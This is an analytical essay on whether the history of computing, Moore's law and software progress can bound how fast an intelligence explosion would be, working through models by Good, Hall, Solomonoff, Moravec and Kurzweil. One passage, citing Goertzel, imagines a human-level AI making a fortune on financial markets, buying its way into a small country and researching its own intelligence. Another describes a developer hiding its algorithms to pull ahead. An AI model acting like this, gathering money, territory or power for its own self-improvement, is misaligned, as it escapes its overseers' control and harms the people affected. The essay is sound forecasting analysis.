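# Can the history of computing and algorithms bound how fast an intelligence explosion would be?

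## What it would mean to bound an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a period of self-reinforcing progress in artificial intelligence (AI), during which AI systems build better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its usual form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

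Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. He expected medicine, among other fields, to make "giant strides every month" after that, and he guessed that it would all happen in 1978. In an endnote, he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science, so he was already using the history of science as the benchmark.

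Good's argument gives no rate of improvement, however. The first machine might design a successor 10% better than itself, that successor might manage a 5% improvement, the next one 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would design a better one, as Good supposed, but none would ever be more than 22% better than the first. The claim that people usually have in mind is much stronger. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of it, describes it as intelligence growing at a rapidly accelerating rate until artificial agents are orders of magnitude more intelligent than their makers. Getting from Good's premises to that conclusion requires knowing how much further improvement each improvement produces. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* calls this the returns on cognitive reinvestment and identifies it as the key issue. *Superintelligence 6* sets out the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version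 of the same idea, in which the rate of improvement equals the effort applied to the problem divided by the difficulty of making further progress. Better machines increase the effort, but the difficulty also increases if the easy discoveries are made first.

The passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it is called takeoff, and the longer it lasts, the more time people would have to notice and respond. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. A legislature can do something useful in a decade, but in a few days people would have only what they had prepared beforehand. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that bigger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems, and that a lead of a few months would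 matter more. For example, a company three months ahead of its rival is ahead by 19% if capability doubles every year, and by a factor of eight if it doubles every month.

IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* rightly separates the question of when takeoff would begin from how fast it would go. No ultraintelligent machine had been built by the end of 1978, which counts against Good's date but leaves open how fast takeoff would be once it started.

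### Growth arithmetic

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so its doubling time (the time it takes to double) stays constant. In hyperbolic growth the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Let some quantity start at 1, and let it double in the first year under all three patterns:

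| Months elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 2.5 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 21 | 2.75 | 3.36 | 8 |
| 23 | 2.92 | 3.78 | 24 |

In the hyperbolic column, the first doubling takes twelve months, the second six, the third three, and so on, each half as long as the one before. These times add up to 24 months, so the formula passes every finite number before the second year ends. Yet after six months the hyperbolic curve is the lowest of the three. An observer with one year of rough data would have little chance of telling the three curves apart.

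All three patterns come out of one equation. Write A for the quantity and let it grow at the rate

dA/dt = kA^p

where k is a constant and p expresses how strongly the present level feeds further growth. With p = 0 growth is linear, with p = 1 it is exponential, and with any p above 1 it is hyperbolic. The hyperbolic column has p = 2. Hyperbolic growth need not be quick, at least to begin with: at p = 1.1 each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before, and a quantity that starts with a doubling time of one year is fifteen years away from infinity.

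Growth can also outpace every exponential while staying finite on every date. Ord's example is a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the next and so on. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. Modellers use the hyperbola for a stretch of the path, which may cover an enormous range of capability, and assume that growth will stop following it before the critical date.

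An intelligence explosion could therefore be fast even if growth cannot be hyperbolic. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) separates Good's recursive mechanism from divergence to infinity. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) sets no threshold speed and allows for an explosion without ongoing acceleration, in which machines replace human researchers and progress becomes much faster, then stays at the new pace. If that pace were ten times the old one, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

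People in this debate have confused growth of 300% with growth by a factor of three. Growth of 300% multiplies the original amount by four, while tripling is growth of 200%. Over ten years, quadrupling every year gives a factor of about a million, and tripling every year gives a factor of about 59,000. J. Storrs Hall's *Singularity, part 3* (Foresight Institute, 2009) states a ceiling of approximately 300% a year on AI self-improvement, but the figures behind it (from 30,000 human equivalents to 5 billion in a decade) imply a factor of about 3.3 a year, or growth of 233%.

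### Speed, duration and total growth

A bound on an intelligence explosion may limit any of three quantities. A speed ceiling is a claimed maximum growth rate, such as "AI labour can at most quadruple in a year". A duration floor is a claimed minimum time between two stated levels of capability. A limit on total growth is a claim about how far progress can go before it stops.

If growth never exceeds a certain speed, any given gain takes a minimum amount of time. At no more than a factor of four a year, for example, a thousandfold gain takes at least about five years. But a minimum time doesn't imply a maximum speed. Suppose each new AI system takes a year of chip-building and training, then starts work a thousand times more capable than the last. The two levels are at least a year apart, but nothing limits the speed of growth on the day of the switch. A maximum speed also doesn't limit the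 total gain. Fourfold annual growth for twenty years multiplies capability by about a trillion.

A limit on total growth leaves the timing open. If algorithms can become at most a thousand times more efficient, that gain might take a century or a weekend. In 1962, Good considered whether machine intelligence has a ceiling and thought it "odds on" that it does not. Ord lists many possible ceilings, from the physics of computation, through the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, down to shortcomings in the particular AI that starts the process. The lower ones matter a lot because an explosion that stalls early may be over quickly and still leave the world recognisable.

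Ord thinks growth would be particularly likely to run into a minimum generation time, the shortest time a full round can take from an AI system to the improved successor it helps build. This minimum limits the growth rate only if the gain per round is also capped. If a round always takes at least three months but the gain per round keeps rising, from a doubling to a factor of ten to a factor of a hundred, the growth rate has no maximum.

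### From a past trend to a bound

Arguments from history all need a measured past rate, an account of what produced that rate, and an assumption about what changes when machines do the research. Authors tend to be most careful about the measurement and briefest about the assumption, though the assumption usually determines the answer.

Suppose a technology has doubled in performance every two years for two decades. Two histories could produce this trend. In one, the same thousand engineers did the work throughout, so each doubling took two thousand engineer-years. In the other, the workforce doubled each time the technology did, so each doubling took twice as much work as the last. Now suppose AI takes over the engineering, and the amount of AI labour doubles whenever the technology's performance does. If the workforce had been constant, the next doublings take two years, then one year, then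 six months, and the formula gives infinite performance within four years. If the workforce had been growing, labour and the work required double together, so the technology keeps doubling every two years.

The assumption about machines can change the answer just as much. Suppose that each doubling also requires a new factory, which takes at least a year to build however intelligent the builders are. Then no doubling takes less than a year, even with the constant workforce, and the model no longer reaches infinity in a finite time. Differences like this explain how Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model can start from facts much like Hall's and reach infinity within a few years.

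To bound an intelligence explosion is to claim that outcomes beyond some limit are impossible. Anyone who claims this has to defend the measurement, the account of its causes and the assumption about machines, in unfavourable cases as well as likely ones. A forecast only has to identify the most probable course, and a best guess has to meet a lower standard still. Davidson and colleagues, for instance, put the chance that improvements in AI software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. This estimate is useful, but it doesn't rule out any outcome. Ord also shows mathematically that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because weak growth over one stretch may be followed by much stronger growth later.

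Four historical records supply the material:

- The hardware record tracks price-performance, the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys.
- The record of algorithms tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises as programs need less computation to reach a fixed level of performance.
- The record of research effort counts the people and money behind such gains, and so gives the price of each doubling in work.
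- The record of world output, much the longest and roughest of the four, bears on whether growth on a large scale has sped up before, and how abruptly.

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Much of the recent debate concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of hardware stays fixed and all progress comes from better algorithms and data.

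### The missing unit

None of these is a record of intelligence. Researchers disagree about what intelligence is, and Ord points to a second, less discussed difficulty, which is that even if everyone ranked all AI systems in the same order, nobody would know what numbers to assign to the ranks. For example, if a chess program gains 100 points a year on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating, its rating rises linearly. But the scale is logarithmic, and each 100 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so the program's odds improve exponentially, at 78% a year.

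Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every existing measure of AI has this defect. One more point on a test may stand for a small step in ability or a huge one, unlike one more degree Celsius, which is always the same amount of warming. Lewis compares two popular charts of AI progress. The first plots an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, and it rises in a fairly straight line. The second curves upwards. It plots time horizons, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Lewis regards the two charts as essentially the same picture with the vertical axis stretched.

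How much AI progress appears to have accelerated depends on how capability is measured. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in 2024 on the group's own index and 40% on time horizons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve, including hyperbolic ones, on four measures of capability. Progress had clearly sped up on three, but several accelerating curves fitted each well, so the analysts could not determine a growth rate. A straight line fitted best on the fourth, a set of machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

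Even growth to infinity can be an artefact of the scale used to measure it. If a program fails once in a hundred tasks, later once in a thousand, and finally never, its average run between failures goes to infinity while its success rate rises only from 99% to 100%. Ord warns that time horizons behave somewhat like this. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on one kind of task, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

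An upper limit on the speed of an intelligence explosion, stated as a percentage growth rate, is meaningless unless it specifies what is growing. A minimum time between two levels of capability is more useful, provided that an observer could check when each level is reached. One such level is matching a skilled human researcher across all of AI research. The dates on which systems first pass such tests do not depend on the scale used to measure capability.

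Most modellers avoid this difficulty by tracking efficiency or the amount of labour. Their unit is the human-equivalent researcher, the amount of AI labour that does as much research as one human researcher. Labour has a natural zero and can be doubled. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI system. But Good's argument was about ability, and a million competent researchers are not equivalent to one researcher with a million times the ability. Ord calls growth in the amount of labour a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also put effort into making their successors more intelligent. Even a proof that AI labour can at most quadruple in a year would therefore not limit how much more intelligent each worker becomes in that year. The measure can also overstate progress. Much recent progress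 has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord suspects that where no such check exists, performance might level off even with unlimited effective compute.

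## Hall's ceiling, drawn from Moore's law and software progress

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who wrote the book *Beyond AI*, argued that a self-improving machine could not overtake humanity overnight. He first made the case in "Engineering Utopia", a paper for a workshop at AGI-08, and restated it in February 2009 in *Singularity, part 3*, the Foresight Institute essay that gives the ceiling of "approximately 300% per year". According to Hall, a single human-level AI would make almost no progress by working on itself, so it would do better to earn money and buy improvements made by others. If AIs took over the whole research field, the amount of AI labour would grow at about twice the rate of Moore's law. Hall uses "Moore's law" to mean the steady exponential growth of price-performance, although the name originally referred to the growing number of transistors on a chip.

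### Whether a machine can improve itself without limit

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, had already asked whether unlimited self-improvement is possible. Many AI researchers considered the idea a mistake and called it the "bootstrap fallacy". Building a human-level AI would not prove them wrong. If people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, that machine can presumably build another like it, but no machine in this sequence is more intelligent than people.

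The sceptics could point out that chimpanzees learn a good deal but will never build a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it, and that people might have a similar limit at a somewhat higher level. They could also point to half a century of programs that had stopped making progress, including Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which Hall thinks came closest to the kind of learning that researchers wanted. In theory, this is to be expected, because the strong initial assumptions that let a system learn quickly also prevent it from learning whatever doesn't fit them.

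Evolution, however, did not stall at single-celled life, even though it faced much the same difficulty as Lenat's programs, since each new structure enlarges the space of designs to search. Neanderthals had brains 10% larger than ours, yet their technology stayed essentially the same for 100,000 years, and Hall infers that modern humans had crossed some mental threshold. Hall also draws on Solomonoff's mathematical work on prediction, which describes an ideal method that finds any regularity in any data. No computer can carry it out in full, but Hall sees no barrier to better and better approximations, and so no fixed level at which learning provably must stop.

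Hall's favourite argument is that the scientific community has no visible upper bound on what it can learn, even though every scientist runs into limits of memory and lifespan and many become set in their ways. The community gets past these limits by replacing its ruling ideas from time to time. If a machine can do one researcher's work, then many machines can do the work of a whole community. Hall concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible, but this evidence can't support so strong a claim. Modern science is a few centuries old, the number of scientists grew enormously over that time, and past progress can't show that progress will never stop.

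However, if a community is necessary, the feedback cannot start until many AIs have reached the level of research scientists. Hall therefore expected a slower takeoff than people who imagined one brilliant program rewriting itself. In 2007 Hall thought that a human-level AI would fill one of the world's ten or so largest supercomputers, that its software would take years to debug, and that early human-level AIs would work as secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. Hall was wrong about programming, which was an early use of AI systems.

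These are delays before the feedback starts, and they don't limit its speed afterwards. In the same paper, Hall estimates that ten years of Moore's law would make a human-level AI 1,000 times faster at the same cost, with no self-improvement whatever. It could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a human lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. (Hall also has it reading an average book in one second, which is too quick: at a thousandth of that speed, a person would finish the book in 17 minutes.)

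### One AI on its own

In 2009, Hall estimated that about 1% of Americans were scientists or engineers and that about 1% of those worked in fields related to cognitive science, which comes to 30,000 people. Hall acknowledged a wide margin of error, partly because many cognitive scientists live outside the United States. Hall then assumed that the 30,000 improve AI at the rate of Moore's law.

From this Hall gets 0.00002 for one person's contribution, without showing the division. The figure follows if Moore's law has a logarithmic growth rate of 0.6 a year, since 0.6 divided by 30,000 is 0.00002. A logarithmic rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so 0.6 means multiplying by e^0.6, or about 1.8, every year. Logarithmic rates are convenient because they add when two growing quantities are multiplied together.

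A new human-level AI counts as one more researcher. If it worked on itself full time and improved by 0.002% a year, it would take about 35,000 years to double its capability. Hall considers even full-time work unrealistic, because an AI has to pay for power, space and equipment like any other business and can reinvest only its profits. He assumes it spends 10% of its resources on improving itself, which is still 1,000 times the share of American society that works on improving AI.

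The same AI could work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year. Because the rest of the industry keeps improving hardware, a fixed salary buys about 1.8 times as much computing power each year as the year before. Hall uses the same economics of specialisation to argue that an AI that excels at chip design should sell designs and buy software, and one that excels at software should do the reverse.

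Large errors in the head count make little difference to this comparison. Hall considers a case in which 300 researchers would have been enough to sustain the field's progress and the AI devotes all its resources to improving itself. The AI then improves by 0.2% a year and doubles in about 350 years, but buying hardware is still 300 times better.

An AI that keeps buying hardware may never grow large enough to do without the market, because everyone else could buy AI labour too. Growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, it would go from one human equivalent to 30,000 in about 17 years. But if the rest of the field grows just as fast over that time, the AI would still do only one part in 30,000 of the work. Hall compares it to a company that wants to make its own chips, which may get better at chip-building while Intel does too.

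Hall's conclusion that it will always be better for an AI to trade follows only if the AI starts small. Hall expected in 2007 that the AI would fill a supercomputer, and one human equivalent is a reasonable starting size for such a program. But training a modern AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a developer can run many copies on the chips it used for training. A developer able to run 30,000 copies of a human-level researcher would start at Hall's break-even point.

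Hall also doubts that an AI would be unusually good at improving its own code. Hall argues that if programming were easy to automate, narrower programs would already have made human programmers drastically more productive, and by 2009 they had not. This evidence is weaker now that programmers have capable AI assistants.

### A leader that keeps its improvements to itself

Trade spreads an advance only if its owner will sell it. Hall also assumes that advances in software quickly end up in tools that any programmer can get, but a leading developer may keep its algorithms secret. It could still buy chips like everyone else, use whatever its rivals publish and add its private improvements on top.

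How much this helps depends on the developer's size. Suppose shared research improves everyone's software at Hall's rate of 0.6 a year, all researchers contribute equally, and a developer employing a tenth of them stops sharing. Its software still improves at 0.6 a year, but its rivals lose a tenth of the research and improve at 0.54. The developer pulls ahead by about 6% a year, and after ten years its software is 1.8 times as good as theirs. If it employs half the researchers, its rivals' rate falls to 0.3, its lead grows by 35% a year, and after ten years its software is 20 times as good.

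Hall's conclusion that an AI that works alone will fall "farther and farther behind" therefore doesn't apply to a large developer that buys its chips and hides its algorithms. But neither example breaks the speed ceiling, because the developer improves no faster than before and its lead comes entirely from slowing its rivals down. To exceed the ceiling, it would have to use that lead to do more research than the whole field used to do.

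The economist Robin Hanson examined an imaginary company of this kind, UberTool, three months before Hall's essay appeared. UberTool sells a few minor patents, keeps its main improvements to itself and uses its tools to make better tools, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints Hanson's exchange with Yudkowsky.

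Hanson chose Douglas Engelbart as a historical test because Engelbart understood by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation is that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

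This is good evidence against a small team with a head start. It is weaker evidence about an AI developer, because Engelbart couldn't copy his engineers. A company with thousands of AIs doing research would have a large in-house community of builders but would still lack outside users. In the same debate, Yudkowsky emphasizes how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work. He thinks this helps explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

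Hanson also lists conditions that keep a leader close to its rivals. When firms need inputs from one another, suppliers share in the winner's gains, and when information leaks, rivals copy the best design. Hanson believes leaks are the main reason the gains from farming and industry were less concentrated than those from the origin of life, when one form apparently eliminated all the others. An AI developer that buys its chips would still depend on its suppliers. We can't tell from Hall's head count whether its algorithms would leak within weeks or stay secret for years.

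An AI could also trade to pay for private self-improvement. In *Semihard Takeoff* (2014), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagines a human-level AI that makes a fortune on the financial markets, buys its way into a small country, hires people and keeps researching its own intelligence. Goertzel expects AI to take a few years to go from slightly below human level to far above it. He bases this on judgement rather than calculation, but combining trade with self-improvement makes good economic sense, and Hall's argument does not rule this out.

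### Thirty thousand copies on a fixed income

Hall gets the ceiling from a deliberately fanciful case. The 30,000 researchers create an AI that can do their work, make 30,000 copies of it and resign. Their salaries then pay to rent computers for the copies. On the first day, the machines do exactly as much research as the people did. After that, the computing power that the same income can rent grows each year at the rate of Moore's law.

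The AIs' research also makes their own programs more efficient. Hall finds this harder to quantify, but mentions a few studies that show "(very) rough parity" between software progress and Moore's law, and so gives software the same rate as hardware. The two rates of 0.6 add up to 1.2, and the workforce grows as follows:

| Years elapsed | Gain from hardware | Gain from software | Human-equivalent researchers |
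|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 330,000 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 12 million |
| 10 | 403 | 403 | 4.9 billion |

These figures reproduce Hall's total of about 5 billion after a decade. The workforce doubles every seven months, so after two years it is eleven times its original size, which also matches Hall's figure. Hall describes the elevenfold gain as the extra programming done by "each human equivalent of processing power", but a fixed amount of processing power does only 3.3 times as much, because only its software has improved. The elevenfold gain is in the amount of programming that each former salary pays for.

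The 300% fits another of Hall's figures better. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, which argues from economic history, Hall puts growth like that of Moore's law at 70% to 100% a year. If hardware and software each grow 100% a year, the total quadruples, which is growth of 300%. The 2007 paper's thousandfold speed-up in ten years also implies annual doubling. But at that rate the workforce would reach 31 billion after a decade, not 5 billion. If hardware and software each grow 70% a year, the total grows by a factor of 2.9 a year and reaches only 1.2 billion. Hall's uncertainty about Moore's law therefore changes the ten-year result by a factor of about 26.

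If the ceiling holds, a takeoff in minutes or days is impossible, at least as measured by AI labour. The AI workforce would still grow tenfold in just under two years and a thousandfold in just under six. In Bostrom's terms this is a moderate takeoff, and it would give governments perhaps one or two election cycles to act.

### Reasons for slower and faster growth

Hall offers the ceiling as an upper bound "given current realities" and emphasises that it already allows for AIs improving their own programs and becoming far more productive programmers than people. It even allows for nanotechnology, since continuing Moore's law for many more years would require it.

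Hall expects actual growth to be slower. Most technologies follow an S-curve, growing exponentially at first and then levelling off as returns diminish. To keep an exponential trend going, engineers usually have to replace one approach with another, which takes search and experiment and disrupts previously efficient ways of working. Processors, memory, disks and communication links also improve at different rates, each with its own version of Moore's law, and the slowest will hold back the rest. Hall calls this the "Amdahl's Law of Singularity", after the rule in computing that the part of a program one cannot speed up limits the speed of the whole. Hall also doesn't expect an entire research field to resign so that its salaries can be spent on machines.

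These are good reasons to expect growth below the ceiling, but the thought experiment leaves some faster routes open. The most obvious is a larger budget. The AIs' budget is fixed in the thought experiment, but investors who saw a research workforce triple in a year might well increase it. If the budget also doubled every year, the workforce would grow by a factor of 6.6 a year, twice the ceiling, without faster progress in hardware or software, though the budget couldn't keep doubling for long.

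Hall also fixes the pace of research in advance. In Hall's model, software improves at 0.6 a year whether 30,000 or 5 billion human equivalents are working on it, although Hall's argument about trade says that more AI minds would speed up progress. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a model by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which a constant number of unaided people produce a steady Moore's law, and progress accelerates once computers do the research. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked how much Moore's law would speed up if Intel's engineers had computers from ten years in the future.

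## Models in which faster machines speed up their own improvement

Under Hall's ceiling, the pace of research stays fixed however many AIs do it. Ray Solomonoff had already published a model without that restriction in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He expected AI to pass a series of milestones, beginning with a general theory of problem solving, which might take anywhere from 1 to 50 years. He allowed another five or ten years for machines that could usefully work on improving themselves and read almost any English text. A few years later, a machine would have roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science. Further progress would be in quantity, with machines matching the capacity of the whole community of computer scientists and then exceeding it many times over.

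### Solomonoff's two equations

To estimate how long the last step would take, Solomonoff used two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d ln x/dt = Ac

Here t is the time in years, and c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, as a multiple of the human community. x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both c and x start at 1. R is the yearly spending on AI computers, scaled so that, at the starting price, R = 1 buys as much research capacity each year as the whole human community has. The constant A sets how quickly a community of size 1 improves computers.

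Under the first equation, machines join the community as fast as the budget allows. Under the second, the growth rate of price-performance is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff assumed that human researchers alone halve the cost of computing every four years, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733. Once machines double the size of the community, the cost halves every two years.

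Another way to write the second equation is dx/dt = Acx. Dividing this by the first equation gives dx/dc = Ac/R, and therefore x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Substituting that into the first equation leaves an equation for the community alone:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, the c² term dominates. A community twice as large then adds four times as many researchers a year, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the doubling times add up to a finite total. This happens for any positive R. Solomonoff gives the time to infinity as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Exact integration gives slightly lower figures of 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years.

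Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 delays the infinity by only 17 years, because a buyer with less money can wait for computers to get cheaper. For very small budgets, each further tenfold cut adds about 13 years, the time human researchers alone would take to make computing ten times cheaper.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring this down to $100 million, and he started the model's clock at that point, which would be 2025. Spending $10 million a year then corresponds to R = 0.1. Solving the equations for that budget gives the following path:

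| Years after the start | Size of the community | Computing power per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5.3 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 8.1 | 4 | 14 |
| 9.8 | 10 | 87 |
| 10.9 | 100 | 8,700 |
| 11.0 | infinite | infinite |

Solomonoff warned that his equations probably stopped being valid somewhere before the infinity, as scientific equations that produce infinities usually do. He worried most about the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. It had done so only because engineers kept introducing radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see enough new technologies coming for several more orders of magnitude, but beyond those "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He concluded that the community would very likely grow by a factor of at least 100 in the 11 years. He compared this to a century of discoveries,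 from relativity to lasers, arriving in a single year.

Limiting the community's growth to a factor of 100 still means relying on the model until six weeks before it reaches infinity. By then a dollar has to buy 8,700 times as much computing as at the start, on top of the thousandfold gain between 1985 and 2025, for a total gain of nearly seven orders of magnitude. If the equations stopped holding when a dollar bought 87 times as much computing as at the start, the community would have grown only tenfold.

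The model also leaves out factors that would change the timing. The machines' software never improves and the budget never grows, and allowing for either would speed up progress. But every improvement is equally easy, and new chips take no time to design or manufacture, so making these assumptions more realistic would slow it down. Solomonoff's machines improve continuously, whereas Ord, following Good, describes a chain of separate systems, each helping to create the next.

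### The same feedback in Hall's model

Solomonoff's model reaches infinity and Hall's does not, but Solomonoff's is slower for the first ten years. With R = 0.1, the community grows more slowly than Hall's ceiling allows until it is about 14 times its original size. Hall's workforce grows a hundredfold in less than four years, while Solomonoff's takes almost eleven. This is mainly because Hall assumes that hardware doubles every 14 months, compared with every four years in Solomonoff's model, and adds software progress at the same rate as hardware. If human researchers improved hardware at Hall's rate in Solomonoff's equations, the model would reach infinity in 4.7 years instead of 11 at R = 0.1.

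In *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, Hall (2013) re-examines this model and the milestones with 25 more years of experience, and offers a revised version. He calls the original arguably the first formal mathematical model of what is now called the technological singularity.

The 2009 ceiling comes from a Foresight Institute essay that makes two different assumptions about how researchers contribute to progress. To show that a single AI would make little progress alone, Hall credits each of the 30,000 cognitive scientists with an equal share of their field's progress, so one more researcher adds 0.00002 to the yearly rate. But to get the ceiling, he assumes that the workforce grows by a factor of 3.3 a year while the rate of progress stays the same. The workforce reaches 4.9 billion human-equivalent researchers after ten years. If each still added 0.00002, their software would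 double in efficiency every four minutes.

That figure isn't believable, but it shows how much the ceiling changes when we switch from one account to the other. The table below starts from Hall's numbers and compares three assumptions. The first results column gives Hall's ceiling. The second is for the case where the rate of software progress is proportional to the workforce, but hardware keeps to its old schedule because other people make the chips. The third is for the case where both rates are proportional to the workforce.

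| Months elapsed | Both rates fixed | Software rate rises | Both rates rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 42,000 | 43,000 |
| 6 | 55,000 | 62,000 | 75,000 |
| 9 | 74,000 | 109,000 | 300,000 |
| 12 | 100,000 | 307,000 | past infinity |
| 13 | 110,000 | 680,000 | past infinity |

The formula reaches infinity after 10 months if both rates rise and after 14 months if only the software rate rises. Under Hall's ceiling, the workforce could at most quadruple in those 14 months.

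Hall's ceiling would still hold if each researcher's contribution fell by 70% a year, which would exactly cancel the growth of the workforce. Under the ceiling, hardware and software advance at their old pace, so research should also get harder at its old pace. Diminishing returns would therefore explain the fall only if research had already been getting that much harder each year. In that case, steady past progress would have required the human workforce to grow by a factor of 3.3 a year, from one person to Hall's 30,000 in less than nine years.

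Diminishing returns like those seen in the past are therefore not enough to cap progress at its past rate. For that rate to be a maximum, either research would have to suddenly become much harder than it was, or progress would have to be limited by something other than the number of AI workers, such as the time it takes to build a chip factory. Hall would need to defend one of these assumptions.

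The assumption would also have to hold almost exactly. If the growth rate rises by only 7% each time the workforce doubles, there are 286 million human-equivalent researchers after five years, compared with 12 million under the ceiling. The formula gives an infinite workforce after eight years and four months.

### How strong the feedback has to be

The roboticist Hans Moravec investigated how weakly faster computers could speed up research and still produce infinite computer speed in a finite time. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 1999) relates the speed of computers, V, to the world's knowledge, W. Equal additions to knowledge multiply computer speed by the same factor, so V = exp(W). If a constant number of people work unaided, knowledge grows at a steady rate and computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research, knowledge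 grows at a rate proportional to V, and V reaches infinity at a finite date.

In the version Moravec considers most realistic, people keep working at a steady pace and computers gradually overtake them, so dW/dt = 1 + V. When computers contribute a tenth as much as people do, progress is only 10% faster than under the old Moore's law, and the model reaches infinity three and a half of the old doubling times later. When computers contribute as much as people, infinity is exactly one old doubling time away. The growth of computer speed would therefore show little sign of the change until quite late. The same equation, with different labels, produces the middle column of results in the table above.

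Moravec thought V = exp(W) was surely too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He tried weaker assumptions and found that under many of them, knowledge still became infinite in a finite time. One example is V = W², which would hold if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. With V = W, growth is only exponential.

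However, these weaker versions fit the past less well. If V = W² and a constant number of people did the research, computer speed would have grown with the square of time, not exponentially as Moore's law describes. To match Moore's law, the research effort must have grown exponentially too. Moravec's original assumption does not require this growth, so the choice between them depends on how many people it took to keep Moore's law going.

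Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the boundary between growth that reaches infinity in finite time and growth that doesn't. Any power of x above 1 in the growth equation leads to infinity, so he tried the weaker dx/dt = x(1 + ln x), where ln is the natural logarithm. Its solution, x = exp(e^t − 1), is doubly exponential, meaning that the logarithm of x grows exponentially. It eventually outgrows every ordinary exponential but stays finite at every finite time. If the term in parentheses is squared, x reaches infinity at t = 1.

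Adding up the doubling times shows why. Suppose the first doubling takes one year. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the number of doublings, the second takes half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so x stays finite on every date. If the growth rate rises with the square of that number, the doublings take 1, 1/4, 1/9, … years, which add up to about 1.64 years, so x becomes infinite by then.

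Ruling out hyperbolic growth would still leave a very fast takeoff possible. Thirty doublings, or growth by a factor of about a billion, take four years in the case that never reaches infinity and 1.6 years in the case that does.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil favors a model in which computing power grows doubly exponentially. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, which together give ordinary exponential growth. He then multiplies the growth rate of knowledge by the resources that society devotes to computing, which also grow exponentially, and this makes the growth doubly exponential. As evidence, he estimates that computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two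 years in the middle of the century and every year by 2005.

Kurzweil also derives doubly exponential growth from networks. If a network's value to each of its n users rises with log n, its total value is proportional to n log n. Putting a similar term into the equation for knowledge gives Moravec's doubly exponential case. Kurzweil rejects anything faster because he finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge when matter and energy are apparently finite.

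Finite matter and energy would eventually stop doubly exponential and ordinary exponential growth too, so they are a weak reason to choose one curve over the other. Kurzweil's choice also depends on the assumption that resources grow on a fixed schedule. Sandberg asks why they would not grow faster as knowledge improved the economy that supplies them, and points out that any such feedback would make the model reach infinity.

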